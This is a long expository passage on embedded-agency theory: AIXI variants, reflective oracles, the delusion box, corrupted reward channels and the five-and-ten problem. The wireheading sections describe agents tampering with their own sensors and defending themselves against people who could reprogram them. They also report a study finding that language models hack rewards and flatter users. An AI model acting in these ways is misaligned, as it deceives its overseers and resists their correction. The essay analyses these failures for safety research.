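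The proof uses a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting selected digits of a sequence. Universal induction is normally guaranteed to succeed when a computable process generates the whole sequence. Joint AIXI has to predict actions as well as percepts, and no program can produce the actions in this example, so the guarantee does not apply. AIXI avoids the problem because it uses Bayes' rule to score its hypotheses only on percepts.

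One repair is to normalize the model by distributing its missing probability among the possible next symbols. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalized model learns any deterministic environment that keeps sending percepts, even when an adversary picks the actions. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, though the question is open.

Together, the two results imply that the original model's error lies in its missing probability. For example, it might give 0.7 to the right digit and 0.001 to the wrong one, leaving 0.299 for no digit at all. Normalizing raises the right digit to 0.7 / 0.701, or about 0.999. The model had nearly learned the copying rule, and almost all its remaining uncertainty was about whether another percept would come. If missing probability stands for death, joint AIXI can keep expecting to die in an environment that only copies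 digits. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI itself expects death less and less the longer it lives. Normalizing removes the error by making it impossible for the percepts to stop, which makes it a poor solution for an agent that might be destroyed.

Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that keeps each hypothesis's predictions of percepts but scores the hypothesis on those predictions alone. It does worse than AIXI's model by at most a constant factor, so it learns the copying environment. But the agent's actions no longer shift weight from one hypothesis to another, although a single hypothesis may still treat them as evidence.

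How much the failure matters depends on where the actions come from. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them has to predict its actions well. In practice joint AIXI would choose its own actions. In the copying environment its best choice is to write 1 forever, which produces a computable history that the model would learn. Wyeth and Hutter have shown that joint AIXI lacks a guarantee AIXI has, but they don't know whether it would ever produce one of the sequences on which it fails, or whether it behaves well in ordinary environments.

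### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI would have a better guarantee if its own behaviour were among its hypotheses. Game theorists say that an agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to what actually happens, including the agents' own behaviour. Adding joint AIXI's policy to its hypotheses isn't enough, because the addition changes its predictions, which can change which policy is best. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same circularity for two agents that each try to include the other among their hypotheses.

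Reflective oracles avoid the circularity that arises when AIXI models a world containing itself. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?"

This seems to invite a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so either answer is wrong. To avoid this, the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. Here it answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs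 1 half the time, and neither answer is false.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use such an oracle to build a class of policies that contains every computable policy, as well as the best policies for agents that are uncertain which policies in the class the others follow. They credit the oracle to a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano. They credit the first solution of the grain of truth problem to a 2016 conference version of their paper, but say that version did not fully solve the problem as game theorists had posed it.

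Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI, the version of AIXI built on such an oracle, an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness. Its hypotheses can represent its own actions, so there is no need to treat those actions as an adversary's.

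When an anvil smashes an identical machine, Reflective AIXI can also model that machine fully as another agent like itself, which AIXI can't do. But Meulemans and colleagues still class Reflective AIXI as "decoupled", because its hypotheses describe environments that contain other agents but not the agent itself.

Nothing in the environment can damage the oracle or slow it down, either. In Soares's game with the heat-sensitive box, an agent that gets its answers from an oracle would never have to consider how much heat its thinking produces. Wyeth and Hutter consider the lack of any limit on computation the approach's serious weakness, and say it leaves unclear how the agent would treat self-improvement.

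Reflective oracles also eliminate missing probability. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.6, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever without output. The oracle has to treat the program's probability of outputting 1 as some number between 0.6 and 0.7, and its probability of outputting 0 as the rest. This assigns the missing 0.1 to the two digits, so a history can't end. The agent can therefore have a hypothesis about its own death only if someone adds death as a percept.

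### Self-AIXI and its own habits

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy. It has one mixture of hypotheses about the environment, ξ, and another about the policy it is following, ζ (zeta). Instead of searching through all possible futures, it compares only the actions it could take now. For each of them, it predicts the rewards that would follow if ξ supplied the percepts and ζ supplied its later actions:

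*a* = argmax *Q*(*h*, *a*; ξ, ζ).

*Q* stands for the predicted value and "argmax" for the action that makes it largest. If the agent picks the best action often enough, ζ learns this pattern and predicts that it will continue. The agent can then use these predictions of its own behaviour in place of a long plan.

This deals with part of the anvil problem. A policy gives an action for every history, so ζ can include the hypothesis that the agent writes only 0s once it has seen an anvil land on its processor. Self-AIXI would then expect little reward from dropping the anvil.

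It can't represent a cause that affects both its actions and its percepts, because it treats its policy and its environment as independent:

*w*(π, ν) = *w*(π) × *w*(ν).

Self-AIXI treats its policy as something to learn about, but not as something the rest of the world produces. A percept can't change its beliefs about which policy it follows, and an action can't change its beliefs about the environment. It might notice that it has been pressing the left button a lot, but it could not conclude from this that its processor is hot and that fewer rewards will come.

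The proof that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI needed two assumptions. The first was that Self-AIXI's own policy is among its hypotheses, which Wyeth and colleagues have since shown how to arrange with reflective oracles. The second was roughly that taking an unusual action does not make the agent much worse at predicting its own later behaviour. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this would hold for all reasonable hypothesis classes. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture by constructing a computable environment and a simplicity measure for which Self-AIXI never comes to act optimally by its own standards, even though its hypotheses include the truth.

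*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes dropping the assumption about unusual actions and making the agent experiment instead. The agent picks a random action with a small probability τ (tau) and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. The paper proves that this agent eventually comes close to optimal.

But random actions are dangerous for an agent that can break. Meulemans and colleagues point out that such exploration may leave an agent unable to act, and that the optimality proofs are compatible with this. Once the agent can no longer affect anything, all policies are equally good, so all count as optimal. A theorem about eventual performance therefore doesn't show that the agent will avoid the anvil.

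### Universes that include the agent

Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues, mostly at Google, combine joint AIXI's single set of hypotheses with a class large enough to include the agent. They call each hypothesis a universe. As in joint AIXI, a universe λ (lambda) generates both actions and percepts. The agent's mixture ρ (rho) of all universes consists of a self-model ρ(*a* | *h*), which predicts the agent's next action, and an environment model ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*), which predicts the percept that follows. Every action and every percept changes the weights of the same universes.

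Meulemans and colleagues' main technical step is a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about ρ itself, such as "Is the probability of this next digit greater than *p*?" The universes in ρ can contain agents that consult this oracle, so ρ has to predict agents that use ρ to make predictions. They prove that a consistent set of answers exists. If the true universe is in the class, the agent's predictions of the world and of itself approach the truth.

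A reflective oracle gives one of the digits the probability that no digit appears. The new oracle leaves that probability unassigned, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest interpreting it as the probability that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. However, all agents that use the new oracle must start with the same prior, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action. They can therefore plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and only approximately. Meulemans and colleagues also build their agents with reflective oracles, which allow unlimited planning but redistribute the missing probability.

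#### Copies and near-copies

A universe is simpler to describe when its agents are similar. Suppose each of two agents takes 30 bits to specify. If they have nothing in common, a universe containing both needs about 60 bits, so its prior weight is about 2^(−60). If they run the same program, 35 bits may be enough, which would raise the weight to about 2^(−35), roughly 34 million times as much. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any prior of this kind links beliefs about the agent to beliefs about its environment, whichever programming language is used to measure simplicity.

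They apply this mainly to cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Let both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. An agent that puts the other's chance of cooperating at *q*, whatever it does itself, expects 3*q* from cooperating and 4*q* + 1 from defecting, so it always defects. Now take an agent that thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player is its exact copy, and that the other player is otherwise equally likely to do either. It expects

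0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.7

from cooperating and

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

from defecting, so it cooperates.

The same link could also matter for an agent that can break. If the agent gives extra weight to universes in which it resembles other machines, it has a reason to conclude, when an anvil breaks one of them, that an anvil could break it too. In the version with the new oracle, the agent can also express that outcome as missing probability.

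#### Does it use what it knows about itself?

Meulemans and colleagues describe two ways of choosing an action. In one, the ideal agent finds the best policy for the environment model and ignores the self-model, so it can make the same mistake about the anvil as joint AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues remark that their agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. A machine that plans to write 1 after the anvil lands is in effect choosing a universe where its processor survives.

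The alternative is a one-step planner like Self-AIXI, which compares only its immediate actions and uses its self-model to predict its later ones. In the anvil example, it predicts that after dropping the anvil it will write 0 with a probability of at least 0.9, so dropping is worth at most 0.1. If it expects to write 1 reliably as long as it doesn't drop the anvil, not dropping it is worth 0.8, so it leaves the anvil alone. This agent avoids the exemption assumption in its planning as well as in its beliefs.

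But longer plans have better mathematical guarantees. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead may never reach the best policy, and that an agent that looks further ahead as time passes avoids this problem. In the anvil example, looking just two steps ahead brings the mistake back, because the agent then picks its second action freely instead of predicting it. The "best policy" in these theorems is the ideal agent's, so proving that an agent approaches it doesn't show how the agent will treat its own hardware.

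Treating its own actions as evidence can also trap an agent. An agent that has always pressed the left button may believe that pressing the right one would be a sign that it lives in a universe without rewards. It then never presses right, so it never finds out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, some beliefs of this kind make that policy look best. AIXI can fall into a similar trap through wrong beliefs about what an action would cause, but an agent that learns from its own choices can also be trapped by wrong beliefs about what those choices indicate.

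A more accurate self-model doesn't solve the problem. When the agent can predict its own choice with near certainty, making that choice tells it almost nothing, so it can no longer get good news by pressing a button. But any other action would greatly surprise it, and it has no experience against which to check what it infers from that surprise, so it may draw spurious conclusions about actions it never takes.

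The class includes universes in which something rewrites the agent's program, so the agent, unlike AIXI, can consider being altered. But the proof that its predictions approach the truth covers a universe that combines an environment with an agent that keeps following its own rule. Meulemans and colleagues list safe self-modification as an open problem. The world also still can't affect the oracle, which all the agents have to share.

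Meulemans and colleagues compare ρ to large neural networks that predict both observations and actions. They concede that any practical approximation will probably violate the condition that the truth is among the hypotheses, and that it is unknown how much of the benefits would remain.

### Giving up the separate agent

All these variants still have an agent that receives percepts, applies Bayes' rule and picks an action. Orseau and Ring dropped this design in two steps in 2012. In the first, the agent's memory is part of the environment's storage, so the environment can overwrite it. In the second, the environment also does all the agent's computing. Wyeth and Hutter describe the extreme case, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that runs the environment.

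Orseau and Ring's description of the agent removes the exemption assumption entirely. Their measure of intelligence also accounts for the time and space that the environment allows, so slow thinking counts against an agent, unlike in the versions with oracles. But the agent is a string of bits, which need not have beliefs or plans, and the description does not explain how a good agent should reason about its own vulnerability. Wyeth and Hutter think the description captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

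In Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021), which she presents as a formal theory of naturalized induction, the agent still has beliefs, but its hypotheses describe the physical world together with the results of computations. A mathematical rule then determines which computations the world is running, including whether it is running the agent's own program. The agent can therefore consider a world in which its program no longer runs, and it does not need a fixed channel to mark where it is.

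To achieve this, the theory restricts what the agent can want. In the theory's original form, the agent can never count running an extra computation as a loss. Such an agent could represent its own destruction and prefer to avoid it, but it could not object to a painful simulation merely because someone was running it.

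## The delusion box

An agent can damage its interface by accident, as when an anvil falls on its processor, or tamper with it on purpose. An agent that controls what it observes may do very well by its own standards without improving anything in the world. Ring and Orseau investigated this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) by giving agents modelled on AIXI a device that rewrites their observations.

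Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) traces the name to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which rats neglected eating so that they could activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. According to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

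### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts. One part acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program *d* for the box to run. If the inner environment sends the observation *x*, the agent receives

*o* = *d*(*x*).

At first *d* leaves every observation unchanged. The agent can later choose a program that sets every reward to 1, or one that replaces everything it sees. It doesn't know at the start that it has a box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it explores until it is confident enough that it has one for their arguments to hold. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs.

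### Four agents and what they do with it

The reward-seeking agent works like AIXI and maximises the rewards in its observations, which range from 0 to 1. Let *P* be the probability it gives to having a box, and *r* the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), even if every world without a box pays the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

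*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.5, the agent uses the box once *P* passes 0.67. An agent that expects 0.9 without the box still uses it once *P* passes 0.91.

The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 the first time its observations match its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose reaching the goal would take 10 steps, but the box could produce matching observations in 3. Using the box is then worth at least *P* × 2^(−3), while actually reaching the goal is worth at most 2^(−10), so the agent will use the box if *P* exceeds 2^(−7), or about 0.8%.

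The prediction-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. As in the copying environment, each error at least halves the total weight of the remaining worlds. Suppose its true world had a prior probability of 2^(−100), and all worlds with a box had a combined prior probability of 2^(−20). The agent would make about 100 errors before learning which world it is in, but only about 20 before learning that it has a box. Once it thinks a box is more likely than not, it sets the box to show something predictable.

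Both of these agents have to overwrite what they see, so they stop receiving information from the world. The reward-seeking agent, however, can change the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone. Ring and Orseau compare it to a person on drugs, except that it can still reason and receive information from the world.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box. It tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Suppose eight worlds remain, all equally likely and all containing a box. A real observation that would occur in only four of them rules out the other four. An observation the agent programmed into the box rules out none, because the box would show it in all eight. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows how its environment works, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent won't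 use the box consistently.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But an agent that only seeks knowledge has no reason to do anything else people want. Hibbard calls its utility function very specialised and looks for a solution that also works for agents with other purposes.

### A box and something to lose

So far the agents risk nothing by using the box, because nothing can change their programs. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent that has set its rewards to 1 can't earn any more, so it only has to keep its program intact. In a simplified case, where the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, they argue that the ideal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive.

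The agents that blind themselves face a harder choice. The prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to notice dangers, but looking leads to prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent might make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats before it uses the box. A wireheaded agent could therefore be dangerous, since the threats include people who could reprogram it.

### Two agents in front of a hacked camera

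The agents that use the box need not be confused. The reward-seeking agent correctly predicts that the box will supply high rewards, and it does not think anything else has improved. It understands its interface well enough to exploit it, so it doesn't make the immediacy assumption. The designers made that assumption if they defined the agent's goal in terms of observations and expected this to produce results in the world.

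Another agent might use the box by mistake. In the discussion of *Bridge Collapse*, a commenter suggested that a Cartesian AI could still try to make as many paperclips as possible according to its model of the world. Bensinger agreed that someone could build such an agent, and pointed to a variant of AIXI by Alex Mennen that has preferences about its environment. But he didn't know whether a deeply dualistic agent would understand what it was doing if it edited its own camera. It might see this as "a godlike way of editing reality as a whole". In his example of the two machines, Alice would think she had filled Everett's tape with paperclips when she had changed only the part that represents her own hardware.

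Unlike the reward-seeking agent, this paperclip-maker is confused, because it mistakes the altered picture for a changed world. Bensinger offered this only as a conjecture, and it depends on what the agent's model contains, since an agent that has learned how cameras work would not make the mistake.

The paperclip-maker may hack its camera even if it thinks the hack is very unlikely to create real paperclips. Suppose it can either make 1,000 paperclips in a factory or edit its camera to show a billion. If it sees a 1 in 100,000 chance that the edit creates real paperclips, the edit has an expected yield of 10,000, so an agent that values every paperclip equally will choose it. The camera will then show a billion paperclips whether or not they are real, so looking again won't correct the mistake.

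If the reward-seeking agent learned that the warehouse was empty, it would carry on, because its goal never involved the warehouse. The paperclip-maker would go back to the factory if it learned this through a channel it had not altered. A better model of the camera would help the paperclip-maker but not the reward-seeking agent, which needs a different goal.

### Valuing the world instead of the percept

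Hibbard proposes such a goal and illustrates it with his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy. He judges their happiness by his mental model of them, not by what he currently sees, so he would avoid anything that gave him a false picture of their condition.

In Hibbard's design, the agent first finds the program *q* that best explains its history *h*, giving preference to shorter programs. This program has internal states *z*, which represent things in the world, including things the agent can't observe. The agent then calculates the utility of its history as

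*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *U*(*h*, *z*),

where *U* is the value of a history in which the hidden states were *z*. An observation is now evidence about what the agent values, and has no value of its own.

One of Hibbard's examples works like a switch with two positions. Every fourth step the switch moves to a random position, and it stays there until the next random move. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so it earns an average of

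(3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

If it keeps the delusion box on, it can't see the switch and earns 0.5. It therefore leaves the box off.

The agent must also learn that the switch and its observation of the switch differ. During training, it can turn on the box for a step or two and see a switch position it chose itself. When it turns the box off, the earlier position comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it. Bensinger's paperclip-maker does not make this distinction. An agent could not run the same test on a box it couldn't turn off.

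Hibbard acknowledges that he gives examples, not a general proof. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so it would lose this reason to leave the box off. Designers also have to describe what they value before they know what the agent's model will look like. If the goal is that "John Smith" is healthy, the agent has to find matches for John Smith and for his health in its model, and it may find neither.

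The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a model-based utility function still depends on the whole history of interactions, because the agent infers its model from that history. Hibbard's proposal removes the reward-seeking agent's motive for using the box, but it protects the paperclip-maker only if that agent's model represents the camera and the paperclips as separate things.

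Defining utility over the state of the world doesn't rule out wireheading either, because the agent's sensors are part of that state. Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that a utility function could give the highest value to any state in which the reward sensor reads 1. They therefore require the utility function to depend only on the rest of the world, such as the position on a chessboard.

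Hibbard also considers whether an agent might rewrite its utility function so that it would enjoy the box later. He proves that the agent won't do this if it changes itself only for a strict improvement, because it judges each change by its current utility function. But the proof also assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, so it relies on the exemption assumption.

### Choosing the evidence

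Writing down a utility function for a vague aim, such as making people happy, can be difficult. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider an agent that treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function. They prove that the simplest version of this agent values actions exactly as a reward-seeking agent does, even though an agent that relies on evidence might seem to have no use for false evidence.

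Suppose a chess program assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The program can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. A working sensor would report 1 after a loss only if losing were worth +1, so the program expects to become certain that it is. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

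The agent's model of the world includes the altered sensor, so it can predict the reward of 1. But when the agent interprets the reward, it assumes the sensor works. It therefore makes the immediacy assumption about its evidence, much as the paperclip-maker does about its camera.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions that keep the agent's two sets of beliefs consistent. The probability it gives to each reward when it predicts its sensor must match the probability that follows from its beliefs about the utility function. After a loss, the altered sensor is certain to report 1, while the program's beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing is then worth

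2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

and the program tries not to lose. In a small simulation, an agent with this rule usually had only states with a working sensor to choose from, while a reward-seeking agent always chose to fake the highest reward.

The result covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the sensor works unless the agent deliberately tampers with it, which is a strong assumption for any real machine.

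### A corrupted reward channel

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper also describes an actual agent that learned to get a high score in a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, though it lost every race.

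In their model, each state *s* has a true reward *r*(*s*), which reflects what the designers want. The agent observes

*o*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*r*(*s*)),

where *C*ₛ is the corruption in that state. If the reward channel works there, *C*ₛ changes nothing. In the shower, it turns every reward into 1.

If any combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, the agent can't learn what is good. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 for showering and 0.2 for baking. These may be the true rewards, or the true rewards may be 0 for showering and 0.8 for baking, with a sensor that reports 1 minus the true reward. The robot observes the same figures either way, so it can't tell which world it is in. Ten steps of showering earn a true reward of 10 if the sensor is accurate and 0 if it isn't, while ten steps of baking earn 2 if it is accurate and 8 if it isn't. Whatever the robot does over ten steps,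 its totals in the two worlds add up to 10.

Everitt and colleagues turn this into an impossibility theorem. They measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an ideal agent that knows which world it is in. Every world has a mirror image like the one in the example, so every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The robot's observations are useless without some assumption about how its sensor can fail.

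Everitt and colleagues consider worlds where only a few states are corrupt, many states have high true rewards, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Under these assumptions, even an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and uses observed rewards only as evidence can do almost as badly as possible. It explores, goes to the state that seems best on its evidence, and stays there even if that state is corrupt. With 100 risky states, its average regret can reach 0.99 per step.

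This agent has the right goal and still fails, so Hibbard's change of goal isn't enough. It lacks a way to find out which observations to trust.

### Asking in another room

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent observes the reward for a state only while it is in that state, so the robot never gets evidence that the reward it observes in the shower is false. Everitt and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in other states, which they call decoupled reinforcement learning. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen what the true reward for showering is.

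Suppose showering has a true reward of either 0 or 1, and the robot knows that its information is corrupt in at most one room. The table lists the conclusions the robot can draw from different reports.

| Where the robot gets its reports | Reported reward for showering | Possible true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shower only | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Shower and kitchen | 1 and 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Shower and kitchen | 1 and 1 | 1 |
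| Shower, kitchen and hall | 1, 0 and 0 | 0 |

If two reports agree, the robot can trust them, because they could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt. If they disagree, the robot needs a third. In general, if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by majority vote when it can observe that reward from more than 2*q* states. A single state is enough if the designers have made sure it is safe, such as a laboratory where they have checked the sensors.

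This works only if the sources fail independently. If the robot carries the same broken sensor from room to room, all three rooms count as corrupt and the vote is useless. The theorem also takes the limit *q* as given. If two rooms are corrupt but the agent assumes at most one is, it may confidently reach the wrong answer.

Some ways of learning values offer more viewpoints than others. An agent that infers people's wishes by watching them act learns mainly about states it could soon reach, so a fault nearby can still mislead it. Stories can describe any situation, and the agent can receive them almost anywhere. Everitt and colleagues think agents with several kinds of evidence are likely to be the safest. They compare such agents to people, who learn their values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents.

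More sources of evidence, such as someone else's count of the paperclips, would also help the paperclip-maker. But a reward-seeking agent could learn from them that showering is worthless and still stand in the shower for the observed reward. A designer therefore has to give the agent both the right goal and independent evidence about it.

If no other source is available, the agent can reduce the damage by pursuing the observed reward less aggressively. A quantilising agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, and stays in the one it picks. If at most one state in 1,000 is corrupt, a threshold of about 0.97 limits the agent's average regret to about 0.06 per step. A random choice will probably miss the states where corruption has inflated the observed reward, whereas an agent that always chooses the highest observed reward seeks them out. This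 guarantee requires many states with high true rewards, and a more general version for agents that can't stay in one state is too demanding to run in practice.

### Do current models pursue the measure?

The corresponding problem in trained models is reward hacking, in which a system scores highly without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented small artificial environments for studying such problems, including reward gaming and behaviour when a supervisor is absent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisited these problems with language models.

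Even without training for these tasks, leading models systematically earned high observed rewards while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives. The paper attributes this to capable models optimising an imperfect measure rather than to particular training choices. As an example from ordinary use, it mentions the tendency of recent OpenAI chat models to flatter their users.

This is good evidence that models can score well on a measure while failing at what it is meant to measure, but it doesn't show whether they resemble the reward-seeking agent or the paperclip-maker. A model may recognise that the score no longer reflects the purpose and pursue the score anyway, or it may mistake the score for the purpose. Good behaviour is ambiguous too, because the paper found that apparently safe actions can result from misunderstanding the task.

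One test would be to explain to the model what the score leaves out. If the model had confused the score with the purpose, it should then change its behaviour. If it was knowingly pursuing the score, it would have no new reason to change, unless it took the explanation as a sign that someone was going to check.

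## The choice between five and ten dollars

In the cases so far, the confusion has only caused problems, such as a wrong temperature, a crushed processor or an empty warehouse. But it also helps agents compare their possible actions. An agent outside its world can consider what each action would lead to, because nothing in the world settles which one it takes. An embedded agent's action is part of the world, so the agent might deduce it in advance. It would then have to work out what would happen if it did something it knows it won't do.

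### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant compare the two situations using the characters Alexei, who is playing a video game, and Emmy, who is inside the world she is trying to improve.

Alexei has four advantages over Emmy. He plays through a controller and a screen, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pictures. His mind is big enough to hold the whole game and every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is trying to improve his score rather than his brain. And he can treat himself as an indivisible unit that nothing in the game can change.

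As an embedded agent, Emmy can't hold even one complete model of her world, she may try to improve herself and do it badly, and some of her parts may come to work against the rest.

AIXI is a theory of how to play like Alexei. If *f*(*a*) is the score that action *a* leads to, he looks for

argmax *f*(*a*),

the action with the highest score. Emmy has no such function. She will take only one action, and it is unclear what makes a statement about the others true. Joint AIXI, which treats its actions as evidence, faced a version of this difficulty.

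### A proof that costs five dollars

Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Its world is a short program *U* that returns 10 if the agent takes the ten and 5 if it takes the five. The agent is a program *A* that can read the source code of both programs. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

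(*A* = 5 → *U* = *x*) and (*A* = 10 → *U* = *y*),

where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five, even though it seems that it should find that *x* is 5 and *y* is 10 and take the ten.

The problem comes from how logic defines "if *X*, then *Y*." The statement is false only when *X* is true and *Y* is false, so it is true whenever *X* is false. For example, "If the Moon is made of cheese, this bill is worth a million dollars" is true because the Moon is not made of cheese.

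Let *P* be the sentence "If the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0." Suppose *P* has a proof.

1. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five.
2. The world returns 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of *P* is true as well, because its "if" part is false.

A proof of *P* would therefore make *P* true, but this does not yet show that *P* has a proof. Similarly, a bank might fail if all its customers believed it would, but that gives them no reason to believe it will.

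Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, supplies the missing step. If a formal system can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then it can prove *P*. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If *L* is provable, then *P* is true." Suppose *L* were provable. The system could then prove that *L* is provable, and by combining this with *L* it could prove *P*. By assumption, if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. So if *L* is provable, *P* is true. That is what *L* states, so the system has proved *L*, and *P* follows.

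The agent can read its own code, so it can go through the three steps above and prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true. By Löb's theorem, *P* is then provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

Unlike someone who trusts a stuck thermometer, this agent has proved nothing false. The statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" is true in the logician's sense, where an if-then statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, because the agent doesn't take the ten. More thought won't help the agent, since it would only confirm the proof.

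The problem also arises with probabilities. An agent that is certain to take the five gives taking the ten a probability of 0. If it then asks how likely a reward of 10 is, given that it takes the ten, it has to compute

P(reward of 10 and takes the ten) / P(takes the ten) = 0 / 0,

which has no value.

Löb's theorem affects more than this game. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own knowledge. For example, if a logic contains the rule that whatever the agent knows is true, Löb's theorem makes every sentence provable, including false ones. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

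### Is the agent rigged?

The example looks rigged, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by having the agent take the five if it finds a proof favoring it, and the ten by default. An agent that accepted any proof comparing the two actions, and checked short proofs first, would take the ten, because the genuine proof that ten is better is very short.

But the honest proof can become longer. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, imagines a world that runs a long calculation before paying out the 10. ("UDT" is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that its earlier self would have committed to.) An honest proof has to work through this calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it and stay about as short as before. An agent that checks short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first. In Slepnev's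 main example, a hostile program gives the agent a spurious proof, and the agent correctly finds it valid and takes the worse action.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* raises the more technical objection that even if *P* has a proof, the agent might first find another proof that leads it to take the ten, so it can't be sure of step 1. Benson-Tilsen (2014) had identified the same gap in *UDT with Known Search Order*. An agent that stops at the first proof it finds about each action falls into the trap only if it knows enough about the order of its own search. It would have to know, for instance, that any proof that the ten yields 0 would come before any proof that the ten yields something else.

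The objection is correct for agents of that kind. Demski and Garrabrant's agent doesn't stop at proofs that favour the ten, so it needs to know only that its search will last long enough. Löb's original theorem takes no account of time, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for systems with limited memory and speed. A time limit is therefore no sure protection. (The same theorem has a more welcome use, since it allows programs that can write proofs about each other to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.)

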